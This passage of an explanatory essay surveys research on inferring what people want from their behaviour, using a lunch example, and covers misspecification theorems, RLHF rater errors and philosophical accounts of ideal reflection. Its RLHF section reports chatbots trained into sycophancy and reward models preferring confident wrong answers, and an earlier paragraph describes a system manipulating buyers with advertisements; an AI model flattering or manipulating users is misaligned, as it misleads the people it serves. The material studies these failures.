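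The general proof works in the same way. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let G be the total that a policy earns over t steps under the reward function R. Under the reversed function, 1 − R, the same policy earns t − G. If M is the highest total anyone could earn under R and m is the lowest, the highest total under the reversed function is t − m. The policy's two regrets therefore add up to:

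(M − G) + ((t − m) − (t − G)) = M − m

At least one of them must be half of M − m or more. Everitt and colleagues then choose the R for which M − m is largest, so that M − m is the greatest regret any policy could have. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a later example with two states, only one of which has a reward. The machine can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half the attainable value whichever state has the reward.

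The theorem establishes only half the maximum regret, and only in the worst case, which is weaker than the near-maximal potential regret that Armstrong and Mindermann describe in their introduction. It also requires the machine to treat every reward function and its reverse as real possibilities. If the machine had good reason to think that the woman probably prefers salad, it could expect to get many more than five lunches out of ten right.

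Everitt and colleagues find their result unsurprising, because allowing every kind of false reading removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. They recommend specifying that connection. Designers might, for example, make sure the readings are correct whenever the robot is in the laboratory. An equivalent for human goals would be a set of situations in which people reliably choose what they want, but someone would have to say which situations those are.

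### Why simpler explanations don't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this habit does not rule out a planner that ignores its reward function, even though such a planner looks contrived.

They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs a higher probability. The argument has three steps:

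1. Any compatible pair produces the policy once the planner is applied to the reward function. That takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. The policy can be turned into a degenerate pair with very little extra code. For the indifferent pair, the program attaches a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, it gives 1 to whatever the policy does and then searches for the action with the highest reward.
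3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as the simplest compatible pair, whatever that turns out to be.

If the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long and each conversion adds at most 100 bits, then every compatible pair is at least 999,900 bits long, and the degenerate pairs are at most 1,000,100 bits long.

The woman's behaviour also fits a reversed goal. Putting a minus sign in front of each part of the sensible pair makes the salad worth −225 and the doughnut −200. She still halves whatever comes later, but now picks the lower total. At the door, the doughnut totals −150 and the salad −125, so she takes the doughnut. A day ahead, the salad totals −112.5 and the doughnut −100, so she orders the salad. Her choices are the same as before and the program is only slightly different, but a machine pursuing this goal would bring her a doughnut every day.

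These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes pages to write out. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the conversions above are short. This requirement seems fair, since most programming languages can reverse a sign or search for a maximum in a line or two. But Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

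A more serious gap is that "almost as short" doesn't mean "almost as probable". Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability. If the sensible pair were 20 bits shorter than the degenerate ones, it would be about a million times more probable than any one of them. To show that Occam's razor picks the wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be considerably longer than the shortest one. They state this as a conjecture and give three arguments for it:

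- **Biases are full of detail.** In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account of someone's errors would have to say how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- **People disagree about what is rational.** Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Psychologists have also found that people give different answers about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of decision theory. Some changed their minds when they heard an argument for one of the answers. Choosing one sensible pair therefore takes information that isn't in the policy.
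- **Nobody has found a simple method.** People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without producing one.

The point about detail is weak by itself. A sensible pair may well be complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the point holds only if the pair is more complicated than the shortest program for that behaviour. If human minds contain something like wants and a faulty way of pursuing them, the shortest program might contain them too, and the degenerate pairs would then need extra code. The argument from disagreement is better because it is about information that has to be added to the policy.

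The same argument might also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. A physicist could account for the entire history of the universe with no initial conditions and a single law stating that exactly this history occurs. By the same reasoning, this theory is almost as short as the best one. The comparison is imperfect, because a theory that predicts correctly is good enough for many scientific purposes even if it divides laws from initial conditions in an odd way. But a machine that serves someone has to separate the reward function from the planner and act on the reward function alone.

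Even if the conjecture is false, the result about reversed goals still holds. "Pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" are equally simple rules, so simplicity gives no good reason to think that the woman pursues what she wants rather than avoiding it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other definitions of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a modeller could then use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest, dividing the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion.

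### Back to the doughnut

Nobody designing a lunch service would consider the anti-greedy planner, so the proofs could seem irrelevant in practice. The trouble is that ordinary explanations can be just as hard to separate. Hyperbolic discounting fitted the woman's 20 real choices far better than noisy rationality did, but only because the noisy-rationality model gave the doughnut the same value in both settings. Each of these explanations fits equally well:

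| Explanation | Doughnut's value compared with the salad | Her systematic error | What the machine should buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She is impatient | −16 in both settings | Overweights whatever is immediate | Always salad |
| Her taste changes at the door | 1.39 at the door, −2.20 a day ahead | None | A doughnut at the door, salad a day ahead |
| She feels needless guilt when she plans | 1.39 in both settings | Marks the doughnut down by 3.58 when she orders ahead | Always a doughnut |

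All three also assume random slips, and all three predict a doughnut 80% of the time at the door and 10% of the time a day ahead. Each therefore gives her 20 choices the same probability, 1 in 3,800. If an observer starts out thinking that impatience is twice as likely as a change of taste, her choices will not change that ratio.

A new experiment could partly help. The impatience model also predicts that she will choose a doughnut about 8% of the time when she orders two days ahead. The changing-taste model makes no prediction about those orders until someone gives the doughnut a third value. If she did choose it about 8% of the time, the discounting formula would look like a good description of her behaviour. But the formula makes the same predictions whether her impatience is a mistake or a taste.

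The problem remains even if everyone agrees on the error. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies an observer who already knows how an agent discounts the future. It proves that if the agent discounts hyperbolically, the observer generally can't infer enough about the agent's rewards from its behaviour to identify the best policy.

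Skalse and Abate illustrate inconsistency with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, as in the lunch example. Before joining, it values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it buys the membership. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. They point out that it is no longer clear what the best policy would do at that point.

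The lunch figures show how known discounting can still leave the goal open. They assumed that the doughnut gives pleasure at once and does harm a day later. Suppose it also has some benefit the day after that:

- 38.7 of pleasure while she eats it
- 154.7 of harm a day later
- 120 of benefit two days later

With the same discounting, these numbers produce the same choices as before in both settings. But without discounting, the doughnut is worth about 4 more than the salad, whereas before it was worth 16 less. A doughnut with these effects is far-fetched, but we know that from what we know about doughnuts, not from her choices. For many things people want, nobody has independent knowledge of when the benefits arrive or how large they are.

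*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under the error models researchers use most often. The ambiguity differs between models, so a designer's choice of error model also determines which questions about the person remain unanswered.

The same ambiguity arises when a machine can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like them. The purchases are consistent with buyers acting rationally on what they want, but also with the advertisements pushing them away from what they want. A machine therefore can't recognise manipulation without some view of what people wanted in the first place.

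### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply, about what counts as a mistake or a good judgment. Any assumption that favours some compatible pairs over others is normative, including the usually bad assumption that people are perfectly rational.

Simulations by Shah and colleagues show how much such assumptions matter. The rewards they inferred were almost useless until they assumed that the agent planned fairly well. That assumption can be stated briefly, and it was true of the agents they tested.

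People seem to tell mistakes from wants without any theory of this kind. If a man puts salt in his coffee, takes a sip and pulls a face, nearly everyone will think he made a mistake rather than that he enjoys salty coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about such things. Since their theorem also applies to human observers, they take the agreement as evidence that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. People may make these judgments easily without being able to write down the rules.

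Shared assumptions could be enough to settle the salt example, but they help less with temptation. Evans and colleagues asked people whether the agent preferred the doughnut shop or the café, and the answers split almost evenly. A machine that copied human judgment would reproduce that disagreement in the cases where an answer is most needed.

#### What people say

Asking the woman whether she regrets her doughnuts only produces more behaviour, because speaking is behaviour too. The policy in Christiano's table includes everything she would say, and the indifferent planner predicts her words as well as it predicts what she eats. To treat "I wish I'd had the salad" as evidence of a want, a machine has to assume that she means it, when she might only be saying what her colleagues expect to hear, and that she is right about herself.

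This is less damaging than it sounds. The modest assumption that people usually mean what they say about their regrets would make many of the strange pairs very unlikely. It would not settle every case, because people's answers about their own values can depend on details as trivial as question order.

#### What happens in the brain

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and an observer who could look inside them might see the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting as though he does. Alice calls, so she matches his bet and they compare cards. Her call is consistent with two goals that are opposites in this hand. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may be attracted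 to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens.

If Alice were a computer program, we could settle the question by reading her code. One version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above half, while another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below half. But this works only if the part of the code labelled "chance of winning" does represent her chance of winning. Brains have no such labels, so a neuroscientist would first have to establish what their signals represent.

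Access to an agent's internal workings could at least shorten the assumptions needed to tell its mistakes from its wants. In *normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong describes a program that searches an agent's code for one part that scores possible histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If it finds both, it reports the scoring part as the reward function. The program can be far shorter than the reward function it finds, so a complicated goal doesn't require an equally complicated assumption. But it can't check every possible agent, and it would find nothing in a human brain, which isn't organised so neatly. Armstrong hopes for a more elaborate version for people, and this idea became part of his later proposal for synthesising a person's preferences.

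Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked Armstrong in an online discussion whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that takes a snapshot of it and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a function would have to contain the normative assumptions, because it would determine which brain processes count as wants and which as mistakes.

#### Assumptions learned from people

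Designers could also let a machine learn the assumptions from human judgments. People have written a great deal about one another's mistakes, and a language model trained on that writing can often identify a bias, the ability Horter and colleagues relied on. The theorems don't rule this out, since they apply to a machine that assumes nothing beyond simplicity. A machine that learns from human judgments assumes that what people call a mistake usually is one.

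That assumption is probably safe for arithmetic and for salt in coffee. For the woman's lunch, the machine would also have to choose whose judgments to learn from. A dietitian might call the doughnut the mistake, while a friend who has watched her eat salads at her desk for years might say the mistake was the salad.

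## What a wrong model of error costs

Suppose the designers side with the dietitian and class the woman's impatience as a mistake. They still have to say how impatient she is. The earlier calculation set k, the rate at which she discounts later outcomes, to 1 per day, but nobody measured it. If k is 3, tomorrow's outcomes count for a quarter and those of the day after for a seventh. Her choices are the same as before, so the doughnut must still be worth 1.39 at the door and −2.20 a day ahead:

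- at the door: p − c/4 = 1.39
- a day ahead: p/4 − c/7 = −2.20

Solving these gives a pleasure of about 9.3 and a harm of about 31.7. Without the discounting, the salad is better by about 22 instead of 16.

Suppose the machine overrides her only when it expects a gain of more than 20. With k at 3 it swaps her doughnut for a salad, and with k at 1 it leaves her alone. Her 20 choices can't show which value is right, because both fit them equally well. Orders placed two days ahead would help a little, since she should then choose the doughnut 8% of the time if k is 1 and 14% if it is 3. But it would take well over a hundred of these orders to tell the two rates apart.

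For a simple choice between these two lunches, the error is harmless. Whatever positive value k takes, the salad wins by about 16 or more. The trouble starts when the shop introduces a lighter doughnut that gives the same pleasure and does half the harm:

| | k = 1 | k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasure of the original doughnut | 18.7 | 9.3 |
| Harm of the original doughnut | 34.7 | 31.7 |
| Original doughnut compared with the salad | −16 | −22 |
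| Lighter doughnut compared with the salad | +1.4 | −6.5 |

The machine buys her the lighter doughnut if k is 1 and the salad if k is 3. Researchers use "misspecification" for a mismatch like this between the error model a machine uses and how people actually decide.

### Options, information and plans

An observer can also be wrong about the person's circumstances. In an essay on misspecification, Steinhardt and Evans describe three ways this happens.

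The observer may not know which options the person had. If the shop usually sells out of salads before the woman arrives, a machine that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes doughnuts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong list of options is sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

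The machine may not have information about what a person knew when they acted. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the machine assumes they knew, it will infer that they wanted a walk. It will also infer that a person who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it, if it assumes they remember the password each time.

Long-term plans are harder to model. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they simply enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the plan could be right every time, but a couple of small mistakes about how the plan works would make it less accurate than the first model. If researchers choose between models by predictive accuracy, they may pick the one that is completely wrong about the goal. The mistake would show only when a shortcut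 to the goal appeared and the person took it.

Steinhardt and Evans accept that the details of how a person works could reasonably be expected to reveal the plan, but the history of language modelling gives them reason to doubt it. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees.

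Assuming the wrong kind of error can do more damage to inference about what a person wants than the error itself. In simulations for *Human irrationality*, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference far more than the type of irrationality affected it when the observer knew the type. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a distant one is beyond their planning range. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

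### People who know they are being watched

If the woman knows that the machine is learning from her, she might order a salad at the door just to show it what she wants. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they simply pursue their goal, and pedagogic if they also choose actions that teach a robot what the goal is. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. A literal person who doesn't mind walking on grass uses the grass and the pavement equally often, so one walk along the pavement reveals little. A pedagogic person with the same preference would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that expects teaching takes the same walk along the pavement as strong evidence that the grass is forbidden.

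Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two possible mismatches is never worse than the other. From best to worst, with ties possible, the combinations are:

1. a pedagogic person and a robot that expects teaching
2. a pedagogic person and a robot that expects literal behaviour
3. a literal person and a robot that expects literal behaviour
4. a literal person and a robot that expects teaching

The proof assumes that the person and the robot share a payoff, and that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. These two assumptions put the first combination above the second and the third above the fourth. The proof also assumes that teaching a literal-minded robot works at least as well as ignoring it, which puts the second above the third.

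They then tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. In half the design, participants only had to earn points. In the other half, the experimenters told them that a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would be added to their own. The robots had to infer which colours were safe.

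As the proof predicts, the robot did worse when it expected literal people to teach than when it expected teachers to act literally. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, although the difference was not statistically significant. People teach inconsistently, and the pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. Simulations suggested that this explains some, but not all, of the pedagogic robot's poor performance.

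Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers much better did not help it. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example. Three people have goal X and six have goal Y. Of the three, two take action A and one takes B. Of the six, two take B and four take C. Compare two models of these people:

| | Chance that someone with goal Y takes B | Chance that someone with goal Y takes C | Probability given to all nine actions | Probability given to all nine goals |
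| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate model | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.33% | 12.5% |
| Inaccurate model | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.08% | 14.8% |

Actions A and C reveal the goal under both models, so the models can lead to different inferences only when someone takes B. B is equally good evidence for X and Y under the accurate model, but better evidence for Y under the inaccurate one, and two of the three people who took B did have goal Y. The inaccurate model does better because its error offsets the observer's initial assumption that the two goals were equally likely, when twice as many people had Y as X. Correcting one mistake in a model can therefore make inferences about goals less accurate if another mistake remains.

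### Which mismatches are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which mismatches between the standard error models and a person's actual behaviour are harmless. They imagine an observer with unlimited data who finds a reward function that exactly reproduces the person's behaviour under the assumed model. They then check whether that reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

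| Assumed model | Mismatches that preserve the best policies | Mismatches that preserve the whole ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy rationality | Any, as long as the person takes the best action most often in every situation | Only a wrong β |
| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person also values keeping their choices random) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

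The result for noisy rationality is fairly reassuring, because people's slips don't have to follow the exponential formula as long as the best action is still the most common one. (The theorem also requires people to take every action occasionally, but Skalse and Abate think most algorithms could work without this condition.) If the salad really is better for the woman, she doesn't meet the first condition, because at the door she usually takes the doughnut.

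A wrong β preserves the ranking of the options but not the size of the differences between them. If her true β is 2, the salad is better by 8 instead of 16. A machine that acts only when the gain exceeds 20 needs to know the size of the difference as well as the ranking.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what each action leads to. The 2022 analysis counts any difference in the best policies as a failure, however slight, and Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to a similar goal. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. But it proves that even a tiny error in the discount rate or in the assumed effects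 of actions rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5, and two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated.

For example, suppose someone values tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's. A bonus of 90 today followed by a charge of 100 tomorrow is worth nothing to them, so adding the pair to their reward function doesn't change their behaviour. If they valued tomorrow's rewards at 0.91 of today's, the pair would be worth −1. A bonus of 90 million and a charge of 100 million would also cancel at 0.9, but would be worth −1 million at 0.91. The inferred reward function could therefore contain a pair that outweighs everything else once the rate changes slightly.

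This is a worst case, and few designers would consider a reward function with hidden payments of 90 million. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid the problem, though the designers would have to be sure they hadn't excluded the true one. The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and it covers models that discount by the same fraction at every step. It is an open question whether something similar holds for hyperbolic discounting, so the change from k = 1 to k = 3 illustrates the danger but is not an instance of the theorem.

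Another of their theorems, about small errors in the recorded behaviour, implies that people with nearly opposite goals can behave almost identically under noisy rationality. With β at 1, someone who prefers the doughnut by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers the salad by 0.01 still chooses the doughnut 49.75% of the time. A slight error in the record would therefore reverse the inferred preference. That hardly matters if the person is nearly indifferent about lunch, but someone who chooses a pension almost at random may have a great deal at stake.

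### When a small error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also start with a negative result. If actions vary continuously, then for any set of recorded actions they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose goal the observer gets badly wrong. The squared error in the numbers that define the reward is more than half the largest possible. The constructed person has a strong bias towards exactly the actions the observer recorded. Hong and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely in practice.

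Their main result gives conditions under which the damage is limited:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the average difference between the assumed and actual choice probabilities, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence, in the situations the person actually encounters. Halving it halves the bound. The result needs two main assumptions:

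- **One best answer.** With the correct human model, a single reward function fits the data best.
- **Strong log-concavity.** As the numbers in the reward function change, the logarithm of each choice's probability must curve downwards by at least a fixed amount, c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla.

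Hong and colleagues acknowledge that log-concavity fails in some simple navigation problems. Even when it holds, the bound may be loose. For a noisily rational choice between two lunches whose values differ by at most 1, the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If the values can differ by up to 5, it is about 300.

Skalse and Abate object that most real cases have no single best answer and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the squared difference between rewards, because two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

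The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues gave simulated agents false beliefs or too little patience, and found that small errors in the human model came with small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved as the assumed model came closer to how they played.

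That test was easy, though, because the only unknown was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The researchers also improved their model by blending near-perfect play with more and more of a policy trained to imitate the players, so every step moved it directly towards how the players actually behaved. Psychologists have no such direct way to improve a model of human error, and the example with goals X and Y shows that a more accurate model can take them further from the person's real goal.

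### When raters make the same mistake

The most widely used error model in AI is probably the one behind RLHF, which trains chatbots on human comparisons. It is usually the two-option formula for noisy rationality, with β set to 1 and the rewards of the two answers as the values. The formula treats any preference for the worse answer as a random slip, and random slips do little harm. If raters choose an honest answer over a flattering one 80% of the time, the honest answer's reward is higher by 1.39. If a quarter of the raters start choosing at random, they choose the honest answer 72.5% of the time overall, and its reward is still higher, by 0.97.

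If raters share a liking for flattery and choose the flattering answer 55% of the time, its reward is about 0.20 higher. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of that difference more precise.

Training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how it happens. (Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief.) In an idealised version of training, the chatbot's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to:

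old probability × exp(training pressure × reward)

Suppose the chatbot starts out giving the flattering answer 30% of the time. The raters were almost evenly split, so the flattering answer has a reward advantage of only 0.20, but training raises its share to 34% at a training pressure of 1, 54% at a pressure of 5 and 96% at a pressure of 20.

Shapira and colleagues show that when a chatbot has many possible answers, weak training pressure makes it more sycophantic if sycophantic answers earn more reward on average than corrections do. Under stronger pressure, a few sycophantic answers with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections earn more on average. The effect almost disappears when the chatbot already answers the same way nearly every time. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose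 reducing the reward for agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

Correcting a known bias can create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They gave the models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer. An older model gave long answers higher scores, which is the familiar bias. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers had assumed that raters' liking for length was a mistake, and they overcorrected for it.

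All five models also rated a confident wrong answer higher than the same answer with an admission of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from a model's internal representation of an answer. They classify sycophancy as a bias that resists this kind of simple correction.

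Length bias is difficult to correct because people sometimes have good reason to want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on questions where raters favoured the longer response. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can shift training pressure to another, because features such as length and agreement tend to occur together.

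Checking whether raters agree won't reveal a mistake they all make. The hungry office workers in Amsterdam, for example, would have agreed about the chocolate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes audits for errors that raters share because of the state they are in when they work.

### Working with an imperfect model

One response is to consider several error models at once. Steinhardt and Evans simulate someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it only on the last day. After six days, an observer who assumes noisy rationality is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, this observer attributes all her behaviour to random noise and knows little more than at the start. An observer who also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

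For the woman at the shop, a machine that gives k = 1 and k = 3 equal weight calculates an expected gain of about 19 from swapping her doughnut for a salad, so it doesn't intervene. This caution protects her only if a model on the machine's list is close to the truth. Her existing choices would also never shift the weights between k = 1 and k = 3.

Skalse and Abate suggest combining observed behaviour with other kinds of data. The machine could compare the woman's orders with the ratings she gives each lunch an hour afterwards. Her impatience at the door should affect those ratings less, so they could help the machine estimate how much she enjoys a doughnut. But each kind of feedback needs its own error model, and the combination helps most when the errors are unrelated. If she is embarrassed about doughnuts, she may understate how much she likes them both when she orders ahead and when she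 rates them.

The machine could also ask her. When its models differ on the lighter doughnut, asking takes almost no effort, and she may have an answer that watching her would not reveal. Milli and Dragan propose building robots that are easier for people to teach, and their results suggest taking her answer at face value instead of looking for a hidden lesson in it. Asking works less well when she is wrong about herself, or when the machine has learned to phrase its questions to please her.

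Steinhardt and Evans mention the idea that people's choices are closer to their values when they have spent longer deciding, consulted experts or tried the options first. A designer who relies on this doesn't need a complete list of the woman's errors, but must decide how much thought is enough and whose advice she should hear.

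## Which conditions count as ideal for reflection

How long the woman should think and whose advice she should hear are only part of what a designer has to settle. An idealisation also has to fix where her thinking starts, what she knows, when she stops and what kind of answer she may give. For the lunch question, two designers might fill in the details like this:

| What the designer specifies | One option | Another option |
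| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reflects | The woman alone | The woman and the people she eats with |
| Starting point | As she is at the shop door | As she is the evening before |
| Information | Facts about her health and her afternoons | The same facts, plus two weeks of eating each lunch |
| Time | An hour | Several years |
| Tools | Pen and paper | AI assistants that answer questions for her |
| Stopping rule | When the time runs out | When her answer stops changing |
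| Form of the answer | One lunch | A rule with exceptions, or a request to be asked each day |
| Review | The machine acts on the answer at once | Her present self can look at the answer and reject it |

None of these options is unreasonable, and eight choices with two options each allow 256 different idealisations. The designer can also decide how much the reflection has to settle. The reflection could produce a provisional answer good enough for now and leave the rest to later thinking. If competing AI systems are already acting, there may only be time for a provisional answer.

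The thinking doesn't have to happen in her head, either:

| Arrangement | Where most of the thinking happens | Does it resemble human thinking? | Can the person understand the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People think for a long time | Human brains | Yes | Yes |
| Computer emulations of people's brains do the thinking | Computers | Yes | Yes |
| An AI predicts what a person would conclude | Computers | No | Yes |
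| Two AI systems debate and a person judges | Computers | No | Yes |
| AI assistants answer parts of the question (iterated amplification) | Computers | No | Not necessarily |

Emulations could get through years of thought in much less calendar time, and an accurate prediction would need no waiting at all. It is tempting to rank the arrangements by how closely they resemble people sitting and thinking, but people who sit and think make predictable mistakes, and a process less like ordinary thought might avoid some of them. (Researchers have also tried to define the reflecting person mathematically, so that an answer exists even if nobody can compute it.)

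### Observers, advisers and equilibrium

Philosophers worked on these choices long before anyone wanted to give the answer to a machine. The ideal observer Firth described in 1952 knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly at once, has no personal stake or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. An act is right if such an observer would approve of it. This definition suits questions of right and wrong, but it is less helpful for working out what the woman wants for lunch, because the observer has no special concern for her and needn't share any of her tastes.

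Richard Brandt's 1979 version keeps the same person but has her repeatedly and vividly confront her desires with the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Nobody tells her what to value, and the desires that survive are the rational ones. If she pictures her sluggish afternoons every time she wants a doughnut and the craving disappears, she was better off without it. If she still wants the doughnut, her desire is rational, however unhealthy the doughnut is. One difficulty is that vivid facts can remove a desire without revealing anything wrong with it; for example, an accurate film of digestion might put her off lunch altogether.

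Peter Railton separates the person who gives the verdict from the person it is about. In a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003), he imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full information about his body, history and circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no defects in reasoning about means and ends. Lonnie-Plus reports what he would want to want if he were back in the actual Lonnie's position, rather than what he wants for himself, and he recommends clear fluids.

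That separation matters because improving people can change what is good for them. A perfectly self-controlled version of the woman could walk into the doughnut shop, take one bite and leave. The actual woman would be unwise to copy her, but might do well to follow her advice and take a route that avoids the shop.

Railton also explains how real people could come to want what is good for them without any such adviser. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and feels better. After several trips he develops a taste for clear drinks when he is ill abroad, though he may never find out why they help. Railton expects this kind of trial and error to make people, on the whole, better judges of their own interests than outsiders are. But he accepts that it is unreliable, and that people can live a normal lifespan without noticing some of their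 most basic interests. It would be hard for the woman to learn this way that the doughnut is bad for her, because she enjoys it at once and the harm comes a day later.

In 1994, Michael Smith added a demand for coherence. On his account, a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of her would want her to do in her actual circumstances. To be fully rational, she must have the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she must revise her desires until they form a unified and justifiable set. Smith expected that all fully rational people would agree about what anyone should do in given circumstances, though no one has met such people to test this. If they would not agree, then on his view there are no reasons of the kind he was trying to describe.

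John Rawls described a method that requires no all-knowing figure. It starts from judgments a person makes in good conditions, when she is calm and has nothing to gain from a particular answer. She looks for general principles that fit those judgments and revises one or the other where they clash. When they agree and nothing is left to revise, she is in reflective equilibrium. The woman might accept the principle that she should never choose food while hungry, then notice that it rules out a Friday doughnut she has never regretted. She would have to give up the principle or change her mind about the doughnut. Rawls (1971) distinguished a modest form, which mostly tidies up what the person already thinks, from a more ambitious one in which she considers every rival principle and the arguments for it. The two forms could leave the same person with different views.

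### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies ideal reflection to everyone alive and proposes using the result to direct a very powerful AI. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

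Working out a volition means predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were", and had "grown up farther together". The last condition is included because people develop their values with others. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and claims he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred hopes to become less hateful, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, then the murder is not part of his volition.

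Yudkowsky names three ways in which an extrapolation can go badly:

- **Spread:** the outcome is unpredictable, because Fred might end up wanting any of several things.
- **Muddle:** Fred's wishes contradict each other. He would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.
- **Distance:** the result is hard to explain to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

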